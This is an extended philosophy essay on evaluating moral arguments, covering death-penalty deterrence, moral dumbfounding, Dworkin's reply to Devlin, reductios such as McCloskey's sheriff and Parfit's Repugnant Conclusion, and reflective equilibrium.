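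The Center also reports that murder rates in states that abolished the death penalty kept following national trends, and that 88 per cent of leading criminologists in one survey said they did not believe the penalty deters homicides. The murder rates count against a large deterrent effect, though less so if those states had hardly been executing anyone before abolition. The survey adds little unless the criminologists had better evidence than the studies the Council reviewed.

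The belief in deterrence is therefore unsupported, though not refuted. If a supporter of executions thinks that the state may kill only when it has good evidence that this saves lives, she should still give up her view. Another supporter might prefer to gamble, arguing that if executions do not deter, we will have killed some murderers for nothing, but if they do deter and we abolish them, innocent people will die. This argument needs a moral premise about how much a murderer's life counts against a victim's. It also overlooks the possibility, which the research does not rule out, that executions lead to more murders and so to more innocent deaths.

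### Would you change your mind?

Before arguing about this evidence, one can ask the supporter whether she would give up her view if executions did not deter. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) asked 500 residents of Northern California questions of this kind. Of these, 58.8 per cent supported the death penalty, 30.8 per cent opposed it and the rest were undecided. Respondents said their attitude would not change if their beliefs about deterrence were wrong. They knew little about the factual issues and tended to endorse every reason that favoured their own side. Ellsworth and Ross concluded that the attitude does not come from reasoned beliefs, and suggested that it may be an emotional reflection of how people see themselves ideologically.

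The answers do not quite establish this, because people can have more than one sufficient reason. A woman who favours executions for both deterrence and retribution can truthfully say of each reason that she would keep her view without it, because she would still have the other. A better test would take away her reasons one at a time and then all together. If she would still favour executions even if they deterred nobody, cost more than prison and were not what murderers deserved, she must either find another reason or admit that she has none.

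People may also misjudge what would change their minds, or give an answer that merely shows how strongly they feel. The same survey offers some evidence of the latter. Respondents favoured a mandatory death penalty for the most serious crimes, but there was no crime for which a majority wanted to execute everyone convicted. Ellsworth and Ross thought respondents had used "mandatory" to indicate how strongly they held their belief. Someone who says that no evidence about deterrence would change her mind may also be indicating how strongly she holds her view.

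Her support may also depend on a fact nobody has asked her about. *Hardening of the Attitudes* (Gross and Ellsworth, 1994) suggests future research on how people compare the death penalty with specific alternatives. A supporter who thinks the alternative is release after eight years may not care about deterrence at all, but would be content with life imprisonment if she trusted the state to enforce it.

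The question is useful even though neither answer shows whether the view is right. If the supporter says she would change her mind, it is worth going through the evidence with her. If she says she wouldn't, the studies are irrelevant and her critic should ask what other reasons she has. Similarly, if an abolitionist who keeps bringing up wrongful convictions would still oppose executions in a country whose courts never made a mistake, he has another reason, which his critic should discuss instead.

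### "Unnatural"

A moral view can also rest on a bad inference from premises that each seem true. For centuries people have argued that homosexuality is unnatural, that what is unnatural is wrong, and that homosexuality is therefore wrong. The argument is valid only if "unnatural" means the same thing in both premises. The table gives four possible meanings.

| Meaning of "unnatural" | Is homosexuality unnatural? | Is everything unnatural wrong? |
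|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Yes | No, since playing the harp is unusual too |
| Absent among other animals | No, since same-sex behaviour occurs in many species | No, since other animals don't cook |
| Using an organ for something other than its biological function | Arguably, in the case of sexual acts | No, since people rest spectacles on their ears |
| Contrary to how people ought to live | Only if it is wrong, which is what the argument was meant to show | Yes |

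None of the rows gives the arguer what he needs. The argument can still sound convincing, because a listener takes "unnatural" to mean "unusual" in the first premise and "contrary to how people ought to live" in the second, and so agrees with both. This is equivocation, the same fault as in the argument about Tom and the bank.

Pointing this out refutes the argument but leaves its conclusion open. The arguer can also answer the objection by choosing one meaning of "unnatural" and defending the argument on that meaning. Philosophers in the natural law tradition hold that human beings have certain natural ends, and that a good life respects them. An argument that uses "unnatural" throughout to mean "contrary to these ends" need not equivocate. But its defender has to show that there are such ends, that homosexual relationships violate them, and that violating them is wrong. The original argument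 seemed powerful because people could accept its premises without considering these claims.

### Dworkin's reply to Devlin

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin combined several of these objections in a 1966 reply to the English judge Lord Devlin. The Wolfenden Committee had recommended in 1957 that England decriminalise homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. Devlin responded in his lecture *The Enforcement of Morals* that a society needs a recognised morality as much as it needs a recognised government, so it may use the law to preserve that morality. He relied on the feelings of the ordinary reasonable person, including disgust, to determine what that morality was.

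Dworkin accepted that a community's morality might count, but he objected to Devlin's idea of what that morality is. *Objectivity in law and morality* (2014) describes his target as the idea that public opinion is a criterion of morality. A moral position requires reasons, and Dworkin argued that some reasons do not qualify, so most people may condemn homosexuality without having a moral position on it.

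A man who says that homosexuals are inferior because they are not real men is expressing a prejudice. If he says that they make him sick, he is reporting an aversion. Dworkin thought moral positions could be emotional, but that the position should justify the emotion, not the other way around.

The man may instead offer factual claims. The Harvard Political Review's *Does Homophobia Count As Morality?* gives as examples the claims that gay people are mostly paedophiles and that they were responsible for 9/11. Dworkin called it rationalisation to rely on claims so implausible that they fall below "the minimal standards of evidence" a speaker generally accepts and imposes on others. This objection is an ad hominem argument in Locke's sense, because it holds the man to his own standards. If he would want proof before believing that his brother was a thief, he can't consistently believe such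 claims about strangers on the strength of a rumour. Finally, he may say that everyone he knows thinks homosexuality is immoral. He is then repeating other people's opinion without saying why they are right.

Only some of these exclusions require the critic to make a moral judgement of his own. He can expose a rationalisation using only logic, evidence and the speaker's own standards. But to call a reason a prejudice, he has to judge that the characteristic in question is morally irrelevant, and the man who cares about manliness thinks it is relevant. Dworkin may well be right that it is irrelevant, but his opponent can reject that moral premise.

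Excluding borrowed opinions also needs some defence. Most of us believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old because others have told us so, and nobody faults us for it. Someone might similarly trust a wise aunt on questions of right and wrong. But a person who borrows a belief about the Earth can usually say why geologists are in a position to know. The man who cites everyone he knows has given no reason to think that they have considered the matter better than he has, and many of them may be relying on his opinion.

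If Dworkin's argument succeeds, it shows that a poll recording widespread disgust does not establish that a community has a shared moral position. It does not refute Devlin's more general claim that society may enforce a morality it actually shares. *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited* (Lacey, 2022) reports that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Devlin had lost his debate with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on this question, but that well over half the contributors to a special journal issue in 2013 thought he had made the better case.

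### Judgements without reasons

Dworkin assumed that people with a moral position can give reasons for it. The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt thought that they often can't, and that this makes little difference to what they believe. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, reported interviews in which people judged several cases and then defended their judgements. One was a standard dilemma about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. Others described acts that the researchers intended to be offensive but harmless. In the best known, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once while on holiday, using two forms of contraception. They enjoy it and feel closer afterwards, but decide not to do it again and keep it secret.

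An interviewer played devil's advocate. If a participant mentioned birth defects, he pointed to the contraception, and if one said the pair would suffer emotionally, he replied that the story ruled this out. At first 20 per cent of participants said that what Julie and Mark did was all right, and by the end 32 per cent did. Many of the others said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which they defined as the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgement without supporting reasons.

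The interviews in effect asked whether people would change their minds if the facts were different. Participants said the act was wrong because it was harmful, the interviewer took the harm away, and most of them still said it was wrong. In an interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers (2005), Haidt concluded that knowing something is wrong and explaining why are completely separate processes. He added that some participants were flustered when they ran out of reasons, but others were "comfortably dumbfounded".

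"Completely separate" overstates the result. The share of participants who approved rose by 12 percentage points, so the discussion seems to have changed some people's judgements. The remaining 68 per cent includes everyone who still disapproved, whatever their reason, so at most 68 per cent were dumbfounded.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the true figure is close to zero. They began with an example of what real dumbfounding would look like. Cassie eats only tuna caught without harming dolphins. Her colleague Bernie gives her a can without the usual label, but explains that it contains skipjack, which dolphins do not swim with. Her continued refusal is unreasonable if she believes him and has no other objection to the can or to gifts from colleagues, but not if she privately doubts his research.

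Royzman and colleagues suspected that Haidt's participants were like the doubtful Cassie. In their first study, they gave 24 students the story and, without asking for a moral verdict, had them rate how believable parts of it were from 0 to 100. Most accepted that Julie and Mark would keep their secret, but they tended not to believe that the act would do no harm. In later studies, participants who still had reasons for their disapproval could be led to show all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which they afterwards took back. When the researchers counted only people who accepted that there was no harm and had no other principle against the act, almost nobody was left.

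They also pointed out that an interviewer who keeps replying that no harm was done is in effect telling people to stop talking about harm. A polite participant who still doesn't believe the story may drop the subject and say that he can't explain his view. Some people also think that things other than harm can make an act wrong. Those who say that incest is inherently wrong, or that Julie and Mark were irresponsible, have given a reason, though the interviewer may not accept it. One can also object to the risk they took, since a man who drives home drunk has done something wrong even if he hits nobody.

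A defender of Haidt could reply that people may doubt the act was harmless because they already disapprove of it, which would make the belief about harm a rationalisation in Dworkin's sense. The first study made this less likely by leaving out the moral question but did not rule it out, since readers presumably disapproved of the story without being asked. However, Royzman and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people's readiness to condemn Julie and Mark correlated with how much harm they perceived but not significantly with how easily they felt disgust. If disgust produced both the verdict and the belief about harm, one would expect more squeamish people to condemn the act more.

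The evidence on both sides is thin. A doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018), noted that direct evidence for dumbfounding was limited to the study from 2000, which Haidt and his colleagues issued only as a university report. *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of course notes, describes a follow-up in which doing a second mental task at the same time (cognitive load) made people more dumbfounded without changing their judgements. This fits Haidt's view that people judge first and find reasons afterwards. But it would also fit people who have good reasons and need a little concentration to put them into words.

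### Does a judgement need a defence?

Even if some people really are dumbfounded, their judgements may still have grounds. Any fluent speaker of English knows that "a red big bus" is wrong, but few could state the rule about the order of adjectives. Lacewing discusses how moral intuition might develop into a similar kind of expertise, and argues that intuition and reason are strongly connected if we take a broad view of reason. A woman who has run a children's home for thirty years may feel that something is wrong with how a new volunteer treats one of the boys. She may be responding to signs that she can't list, and her colleagues would be foolish to ignore her.

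But she has had thirty years to check feelings like this against facts, such as whether a volunteer was later caught hurting a child. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about whether harmless incest is wrong. Expertise is therefore a reason to trust some people's unexplained suspicions about the facts, but a much weaker reason to trust an unexplained moral judgement about a case whose facts we already know.

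The interviewer may be unable to defend his own view either. He assumes that an act is wrong only if it harms someone. If that is an ultimate principle for him, the participant who says that incest is just wrong is no worse off in this respect.

The participant has some reason to be less sure of himself, though. In the 1950s most white Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people, and many were as certain about it as anyone is about Julie and Mark. When their claims about biology and unhappy children turned out to be false, many still disapproved and said it just wasn't right.

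## When is an unacceptable consequence a reason to give up a principle?

An opponent of interracial marriage could have built an argument on that feeling. They could have said that if the law ought to treat people of every race alike, it ought to let black and white people marry each other, but that it ought not to let them, and therefore it is false that the law ought to treat people of every race alike. This is modus tollens, the pattern Ross used when he argued from a preventable accident to the conclusion that we need not keep every promise. Both arguments are valid. Yet most people today accept Ross's conclusion and still believe in racial equality, so they must think that only some unwelcome consequences count against a principle.

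### Contradictions and unwelcome results

Philosophers use *reductio*, short for *reductio ad absurdum*, for an argument that rejects a principle because it has an unacceptable consequence. Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for an argument that derives a contradiction from a supposition. For example, suppose there is a largest whole number. Adding one gives a larger number, so the largest number is not the largest. Nobody can save the supposition by accepting this contradiction.

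A few moral principles fail because they imply a contradiction. Someone might hold that an act is wrong if anybody disapproves of it and not wrong if anybody approves of it. If Ruth approves of boxing and Paul disapproves, this principle implies that boxing is both wrong and not wrong. Its holder could amend it, perhaps by saying that boxing is wrong for Paul but not for Ruth, but he can't keep it as it stands.

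Most reductios in ethics end in a statement that is consistent but that the principle's defender does not want to believe. He can therefore keep the principle by accepting the statement. If the principle implies the consequence, someone who is sure the consequence is false will reject the principle, but someone who is sure of the principle will accept the consequence.

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a man who passes a drowning child ought to save the child even if he gets his suit muddy, and that for the same reason we ought to give a great deal of money to famine relief. Harman (2010), in *Is it Reasonable to “Rely on Intuitions” in Ethics?*, points out that a reader can accept this connection and reason backwards. A reader who is sure that he has no duty to give so much can conclude that the man has no duty to save the child. Singer's argument doesn't rule out this conclusion,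 though few people would want to accept it.

### McCloskey's sheriff

The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey devised one of the best-known moral reductios of utilitarianism. Singer notes in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that McCloskey was writing when lynchings were still possible in the American South. He imagined a white mob about to lynch half a dozen innocent people in revenge for a rape, and a sheriff who could prevent this by framing one innocent man. In another version, riots will kill hundreds of people unless the sheriff frames and executes an innocent man. One death is a smaller loss of happiness than hundreds, so utilitarianism seems to imply that the sheriff ought to frame him.

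Utilitarians usually reply by adding more consequences. Somebody may find out what the sheriff did, and if people then lose confidence in the law, the result could be worse than the riots. This is a good answer in most real cases, but McCloskey could change the story so that the sheriff has excellent evidence that nobody will find out. Another reply, rule-utilitarianism, is that we should judge acts by rules, and judge the rules by how much happiness they produce. *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (McCloskey, 1965) objects that this view also justifies punishments that most people think unjust. An unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

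The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart accepted the consequence. In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with Williams, he agreed that a utilitarian who tells the sheriff to refuse has given up utilitarianism. But he protested when McCloskey described him as "happy" with this result. Smart hoped that the case would never be more than a logical possibility, and he pointed out that a utilitarian can consistently hope so, since every injustice causes misery. (Philosophers later joked that to "outsmart" an opponent is to accept the conclusion of his reductio.)

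Smart also suggested why we might recoil from the sheriff even if he acts rightly. A man who could bring himself to frame an innocent person would be dangerous, because he would be capable of terrible things if he were tempted to act wrongly. A utilitarian might therefore prefer people to be too squeamish to do the right thing in such extreme cases. This may explain part of our reaction, but probably not all of it. Suppose the sheriff is a timid man who has never hurt anyone, frames the victim in tears and dies of a heart attack that night. He is no longer a danger to anybody, but many people will still think he did wrong.

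Smart was more persuasive about the alternative. If the sheriff must refuse, he must let hundreds of people die painful deaths, and Smart found this very unpalatable too. McCloskey's side can answer that the rioters would be responsible for those deaths, not the sheriff, but this only helps people who already think it matters who does the killing, which a utilitarian denies. Smart doubted that we could solve the problem as Ross would, by balancing justice against happiness, because he felt pulled first one way and then the other. He thought it quite possible that no ethical theory fits all our attitudes, since each of us has probably had several incompatible moral upbringings. If so, a horrible consequence does not show that we should reject a theory, because every rival may have one too.

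Williams used cases differently in his half of the book. In one, a botanist wanders into a jungle village where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent people, and their captain will spare nineteen if the botanist shoots the twentieth himself. Williams thought that utilitarianism could not account for how difficult this decision is. As Singer notes, he did not say that shooting would necessarily be wrong. A utilitarian cannot meet the objection just by accepting that the botanist should shoot, because Williams might agree. The utilitarian has to explain why a choice that his theory makes easy should trouble a decent person, or argue that it should not.

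### Thomson's violinist

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson aimed at a much smaller target in *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). Sider, in *Thomson on Abortion*, sets out the argument she opposed roughly as follows:

1. A fetus has a right to life.
2. That right outweighs a person's right to control what happens to their own body.
3. If those two claims hold, it is wrong to have an abortion, unless perhaps the mother would otherwise die.
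4. So it is wrong to have an abortion, with the same possible exception.

Thomson granted premise 1 for the sake of argument, though many people would attack it. She imagined a healthy man who wakes up in a hospital bed and finds that kidnappers have connected his kidneys to a famous violinist. The violinist will die unless he stays connected for nine months, and nobody else can help. Thomson thought that the man may disconnect himself, even though the violinist has as strong a right to life as anyone else. If he may, premise 3 is doubtful, because it assumes that when two rights conflict, everyone must do whatever is necessary to make the stronger one prevail.

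An opponent of abortion could say that the man must stay in bed for the nine months. But if a stranger's right to life is stronger than a person's right to control his own body, that person can be required to do much more. If his kidney is the only match for a stranger who will die without a transplant, he must give it up. Few people who argue against abortion would accept this.

An opponent of abortion is more likely to amend the premise. The kidnapped man did nothing to make the violinist depend on him, whereas most pregnant women chose to have sex. So perhaps people must sustain a life if their voluntary act made it dependent on them. This principle permits the man to leave, but some opponents will regret that it gives no reason to oppose abortion after rape. They might instead say that disconnecting the violinist only lets him die, while abortion kills the fetus. Thomson's supporters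 can then look for a case that tests this distinction.

The violinist example attacks only one argument against abortion, so it leaves open whether abortion is wrong. It achieves less in that respect than McCloskey's sheriff example would if it succeeded, but it is harder to resist. A utilitarian who says that the sheriff must refuse has to abandon the theory he uses to answer every other moral question. Someone who gives up the assumption about conflicting rights may lose nothing he cared about, and may never have noticed he was making it. A reductio is most likely to succeed when the person who holds the principle has little other reason to believe it.

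### The limits of confidence

If a principle P entails a verdict C, then C is true in every possible situation in which P is true. So P cannot be more probable than C, and nobody should be more confident of P than of C.

Suppose a man has 0.8 confidence in utilitarianism but only 0.1 confidence that the sheriff ought to frame the innocent man in McCloskey's strengthened story. Then at least 0.7 of his confidence goes to the idea that utilitarianism is true and the sheriff ought not to do it. This combination is impossible, so he must change something. He can lower his confidence in utilitarianism to 0.1, raise his confidence in the verdict to 0.8, or settle on a point in between, such as 0.4 for both. (The two numbers need not be equal. He could give 0.3 to utilitarianism and 0.5 to the verdict, because the sheriff might have to frame the man for some reason that isn't utilitarian.)

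Coherence does not determine which of these he should choose. One way to find a compromise is to treat his two starting opinions as independent, work out his confidence in each combination, rule out the impossible one, and scale up his confidence in the others until the total is 1 again.

| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism is true and the sheriff ought to frame the man | 0.08 | 0.29 |
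| Utilitarianism is true and the sheriff ought not to | 0.72 | 0 |
| Utilitarianism is false and the sheriff ought to | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Utilitarianism is false and the sheriff ought not to | 0.18 | 0.64 |

He ends up with about 0.29 confidence in utilitarianism and 0.36 in the verdict. His confidence in utilitarianism falls further than his confidence that the verdict is false, because he started out 0.8 sure of the first and 0.9 sure of the second. The assumption of independence is the weak point. His 0.8 was too high to begin with if he was that confident only because he had been thinking about hospitals and charities, where he likes what utilitarianism implies.

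The calculation also shows why philosophers like invented cases. A principle entails a verdict on a real sheriff only when combined with beliefs about riots, juries and the chance of discovery. A utilitarian who dislikes the verdict can question those beliefs and remain just as confident in his theory. In an invented case the author stipulates the facts, so only the principle and the verdict are left to question.

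All this assumes that people can have degrees of belief in moral claims. A cognitivist can accept that without much difficulty. Few people could say whether their confidence in utilitarianism is nearer 0.6 or 0.7, but the rule requires only that they be no more confident of the principle than of what it entails. The assumption is harder for an emotivist to explain, because the strength of an attitude is not the same as confidence. A woman may disapprove of murder far more strongly than of jumping a queue and still be equally certain that both are wrong. The emotivist therefore needs some feature of an attitude other than its strength to correspond to her certainty.

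### Rawls and reflective equilibrium

Critics of utilitarianism often write as though we should obviously give up a principle when it conflicts with our intuition about a case. Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, discusses a doctor who could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy one for his organs. Almost everyone has the intuition that this would be wrong, but utilitarianism implies that the doctor ought to do it, so the critics conclude that utilitarianism is false. Fanselow observes that the argument is invalid as stated, because nothing follows about a theory from the fact that people have an intuition against it. The critics could add the premise that a theory is false if it conflicts with any intuition, but our intuitions conflict with each other, so this premise would lead to incoherence. If only some conflicts count, the critics have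 to show that this is one of them.

Harman makes such arguments valid by using the premise that killing the healthy patient is wrong, rather than the premise that people find it wrong. In her view, philosophers who argue from cases normally rely on the moral claim itself, so accusing them of relying on intuitions is misleading. But a utilitarian can still ask why he should believe that killing the patient is wrong.

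The American philosopher John Rawls proposed in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that we should sometimes revise our principles and sometimes our judgements about cases, until the two fit. He called the result reflective equilibrium. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a university course, describes a procedure in which we first filter our moral judgements. Rawls would discard any that we made when we were frightened, upset or likely to gain from the answer. We then propose principles that account for the remaining judgements, and where a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise one of them.

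Suppose a nurse in a casualty department believes that the sickest patient should always go first. One night the sickest patient is past saving, and a man with a bleeding artery will die if he waits. She sends the bleeding man in and changes her principle to say that the patient with the most to gain from quick treatment should go first. Later she wants to move an old school friend with a sprained wrist to the front of the queue. This time she keeps the principle and decides that the feeling was favouritism.

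Rawls's method involves more than fitting principles to our reactions to cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes his remark that people have considered judgements "at all levels of generality", including first principles. A utilitarian's conviction that everyone's happiness matters equally can therefore be included from the start, alongside McCloskey's conviction about the sheriff. The beliefs must also be more than consistent, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that some must support others or provide the best explanation of them. The nurse's amended principle explains why she was right to send in the bleeding man, whereas a list of her decisions would be consistent but would not explain them.

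However, the method does not determine whether the sheriff case should change our principle or our verdict. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, whom Fanselow quotes, suggested that reflective equilibrium might be "another name for the problem". Fanselow proposes that when two beliefs conflict, we should keep whichever contributes more to the coherence of our beliefs as a whole.

Fanselow's rule makes the method more definite, but different people will still get different answers. Smart uses utilitarianism to explain his views about war, charity and punishment, while his discomfort about the sheriff supports hardly anything else he believes, so under the rule he should probably keep utilitarianism. McCloskey's verdict on the sheriff fits with many other beliefs about guilt, trials and what criminals deserve, so he should probably keep the verdict. If coherence is all that matters, both have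 done what they should.

Supporters of *wide* reflective equilibrium hope to reduce such differences by bringing in philosophical arguments and evidence about where our judgements come from. Singer objected that if the method takes in every relevant argument, it has no alternative, so recommending it is trivial. Schmidt replied that it rules out strong foundationalism, which can be understood as the view that certain basic moral beliefs are secure however our other beliefs change. Schmidt is right that the method is not empty, since someone who treats utilitarianism as beyond revision is not following it, but it excludes very few of the people who disagree about the sheriff.

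### Do case judgements deserve our trust?

Singer thinks that Rawls gave case judgements a role they shouldn't have. Rawls compared moral theories with scientific ones, which have to fit the observations, even if scientists sometimes dismiss an odd result as an error. Singer replied that a scientific theory is meant to explain the observations, but a moral theory is not meant to explain why people have the moral opinions they have. A moral theory could conflict with all of those opinions and still be better than one that matched them. Many people's feelings about suicide and euthanasia, for example, may be left over from nearly two thousand years of Christianity, even if those people no longer regard it as a moral authority.

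Singer also relied on brain scans by the American psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues. Most people say you should divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. They also say you should not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop the trolley, although this too would kill one person and save five. Greene found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people judged "personal" cases like the footbridge, and that those who approved of such acts took longer to answer. Singer described the results as preliminary but thought it worth asking what would follow if they were sound.

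It is not obvious what follows from this, because a feeling can be a response to something that matters, and a utilitarian's concern for the five people on the track is presumably a feeling too. Showing that people are mistaken about the footbridge also requires showing that it makes no moral difference whether you push a man or pull a switch, which a brain scan cannot do. Smart, who was tempted to discount anti-utilitarian feelings as products of childhood conditioning, had already conceded that approval of utilitarianism might be a product of conditioning too.

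*Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (Singer, 2005) offers a more promising explanation, based on heuristics, or mental rules of thumb. "Don't push people off bridges" is an excellent rule of thumb. If we have absorbed it thoroughly, pushing the stranger will feel wrong even in the rare case where it does more good than harm. This would explain the feeling without assuming that it detects a moral fact. But a rule of thumb must serve some purpose, and Singer's opponents can say that this one also protects people's right not to be used to stop a trolley.

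Harman argues that the reasons for distrusting judgements about cases apply equally to general principles. If people's disagreement about the footbridge is a reason to distrust what they say about it, their disagreement about utilitarianism is a reason to distrust the theory. If it is a mistake to believe something because it seems true, that applies to "happiness is all that matters" as much as to "he shouldn't push the stranger". She adds that we often don't form case judgements because they seem true. People who first hear about the doctor and his five patients may already have been implicitly committed to the belief that he mustn't cut up a healthy person to save them. Singer himself used the drowning child to support a general principle. He could say that he was arguing ad hominem, from a judgement his readers already made, but a utilitarian who says this can't object when McCloskey's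 readers argue from their own judgement about the sheriff.

Harman's treatment of disagreement is less convincing. She imagines a woman, Anne, who believes that it would be wrong to push the stranger, and then learns that many people who have thought just as hard about the case disagree. Harman thinks that if Anne's belief was justified before, it still is, and Anne may conclude that the others are mistaken. But the others can say the same about Anne, and she may have no way to tell whose belief was justified in the first place. Harman also mentions a milder view, that Anne should become less certain without giving up her belief, and this seems more sensible. Anne's belief can still count heavily against utilitarianism, because if her confidence that pushing is wrong falls from 0.95 to 0.7, she can give utilitarianism a probability of at most 0.3.

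### Strange cases

Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, thought that McCloskey's examples were often fanciful and that this made them much weaker. He had a point if readers can't believe the story. Many of Royzman's participants doubted the story's claim that Julie and Mark would come to no harm. Readers who condemn the sheriff may likewise be imagining that he will probably get caught, in which case a utilitarian would condemn him too. Critics of utilitarianism should therefore ask readers how likely they think discovery is before relying on their verdict.

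According to Harman, the best-known cases are not so strange. People do sometimes learn from a donor database that only they can save a stranger's life, and a doctor could well have five dying patients and a healthy one in the same hospital. If we met such a doctor, we would not say that his situation was too odd to judge. A lynch mob is no odder, but McCloskey's strengthened story is unrealistic in letting the sheriff be sure that the truth will never come out.

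Pairs of cases that differ in only one respect can also be useful. The philosopher Jonathan Glover compared many realistic cases in *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977). In one pair, described in a review in La Vie des idées, two doctors want to relieve a dying patient's suffering. One refuses further care, and the other gives a lethal substance. The intentions and results are the same, so Glover concluded that the difference between killing the patient and letting him die does not matter in itself. Someone who condemns only the lethal dose must find another difference between the doctors or change his mind about one of them.

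Glover thought that comparisons like these should sometimes overturn firm convictions. People care far more about rescuing one trapped miner than about safety measures that might save many lives, but he regarded this as a fact about our psychology with no direct bearing on what we ought to do. Sprigge, defending utilitarianism, made the related point that a theory that never clashed with ordinary opinion could not be used to criticise that opinion. A principle of racial equality, for example, would have been of little use in 1955 if it had implied nothing that white Americans disliked.

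### The Repugnant Conclusion

The British philosopher Derek Parfit presented one of moral philosophy's most disputed reductios in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His Repugnant Conclusion says that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The total view, which ranks populations by their total wellbeing, implies this because enough tiny amounts of wellbeing add up to more than any fixed total.

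Rejecting the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion. *What is your confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a forum post, derives it in many small steps from premises that are weaker than the total view. With suitable numbers, two steps are enough:

| Population | People | Wellbeing of each | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1,000 billion |
| A+ | 10 billion and another 1,000 billion | 101 and 1 | 2,010 billion |
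| Z | 1,010 billion | 2 | 2,020 billion |

Everyone in A is better off in A+, which also contains a thousand billion extra people whose lives are worth living, so A+ seems better than A. Z has as many people as A+, but its total and average wellbeing are higher and everyone has an equal share, so Z seems better than A+. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A, even though everyone's life in Z is barely worth living.

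Each of the three premises is hard to deny: that such additions are an improvement, that more wellbeing equally shared is an improvement, and that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. As with the four beliefs about meat, someone who is 90 per cent sure of each premise must be at least 70 per cent sure of the Repugnant Conclusion. If she gives it only 5 per cent, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 95 per cent, and she has to say which premises she doubts. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) write in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that theorems in this field show that every possible approach has at least one implication that seems counterintuitive. The theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent. Smart had already suspected that our moral feelings were inconsistent.

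For decades, much of the research on population ethics aimed to find a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Twenty-nine philosophers and economists who thought this aim had received too much attention published a joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it entails the conclusion, and that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They also agreed that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from many plausible principles. They did not say that the conclusion is true, or whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

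The signatories disagreed about why. Some distrust the intuition because nobody can picture a thousand billion people, and because we may imagine ourselves in each population and prefer the one we would rather live in. We may also underestimate how much small benefits add up to, or picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. The last suggestion is easy to check by describing a life in Z in more detail and asking whether the person living it has reason to be glad of it. The point about large numbers is weaker than it looks, because we can't picture the ten billion people in A either, and the intuition may depend on how good each life is rather than on how many there are.

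Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that the intuition counts against total views only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant, and that some instances do not. This requirement is logically too strong, because the total view implies every instance and so is false if even one is false. But Tännsjö's examples may still weaken the intuition. If two instances have the same structure and only one repels us, something other than the structure may be causing our reaction.

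Other signatories think the Repugnant Conclusion may be ill-defined, because it may not be clear what makes a life barely worth living, or that it has little practical importance, because such a huge population could never exist. The practical point is a good reason for a government not to worry about the conclusion. It is a weaker reply to someone testing a theory, since a theory can be false because of what it implies about cases that never arise.

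It is significant that so many specialists, for such different reasons, deny that the reductio is decisive. But nobody surveyed those who did not sign, so the statement doesn't show how opinion in the field divides. If a reader finds the conclusion obviously false and isn't convinced by any of the explanations of her intuition, the 29 signatures give her some reason to be less sure, but no reason to doubt one premise rather than another.

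Late in his career, Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the conclusion a "mistake", saying that we can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible. He was right if "merely claiming" means calling a conclusion implausible and refusing to think further. But someone who has examined a conclusion carefully and still has good reason to think it false also has reason to doubt the premises, however strong they looked. Zuber and colleagues quote Parfit's remark with approval, but acknowledge that he might never have agreed with their three claims.

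## Is it honest to argue from values one does not share?

An economist who does not value total wellbeing can still show someone who values it that doing so leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. She is arguing ad hominem, that is, from a premise her listener accepts and she rejects. Her argument is as valid as it would be if she believed the premise. But people often feel tricked when they learn that a speaker didn't believe his own premises.

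Suppose a congregation is deciding whether to let homeless people sleep in the church hall. An atheist says, "Christ is in every stranger, so you should open the hall." He is lying, because he has asserted something he thinks is false and wants people to believe him. If he says, "You believe that Christ is in every stranger, so you should open the hall," he has claimed only that they believe it and should act on it, and he may think both claims are true. Even then he can mislead them without saying anything false, for instance by joining in the prayers beforehand so that they take him for a Christian.

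### Reasoning from conjecture

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, started from the fact that people in a free society disagree about religion and how to live. He thought that officials and candidates who argue about basic rights should therefore give reasons that other citizens, as free and equal, could reasonably accept. He called this public reason. Public reason has little force for someone who thinks his religion forbids him to support a liberal democracy. Rawls suggested that we can reason from conjecture with such a person. We argue from what we take to be his basic doctrine and try to show him that, despite what he may think, he can accept a reasonable conception of political justice.

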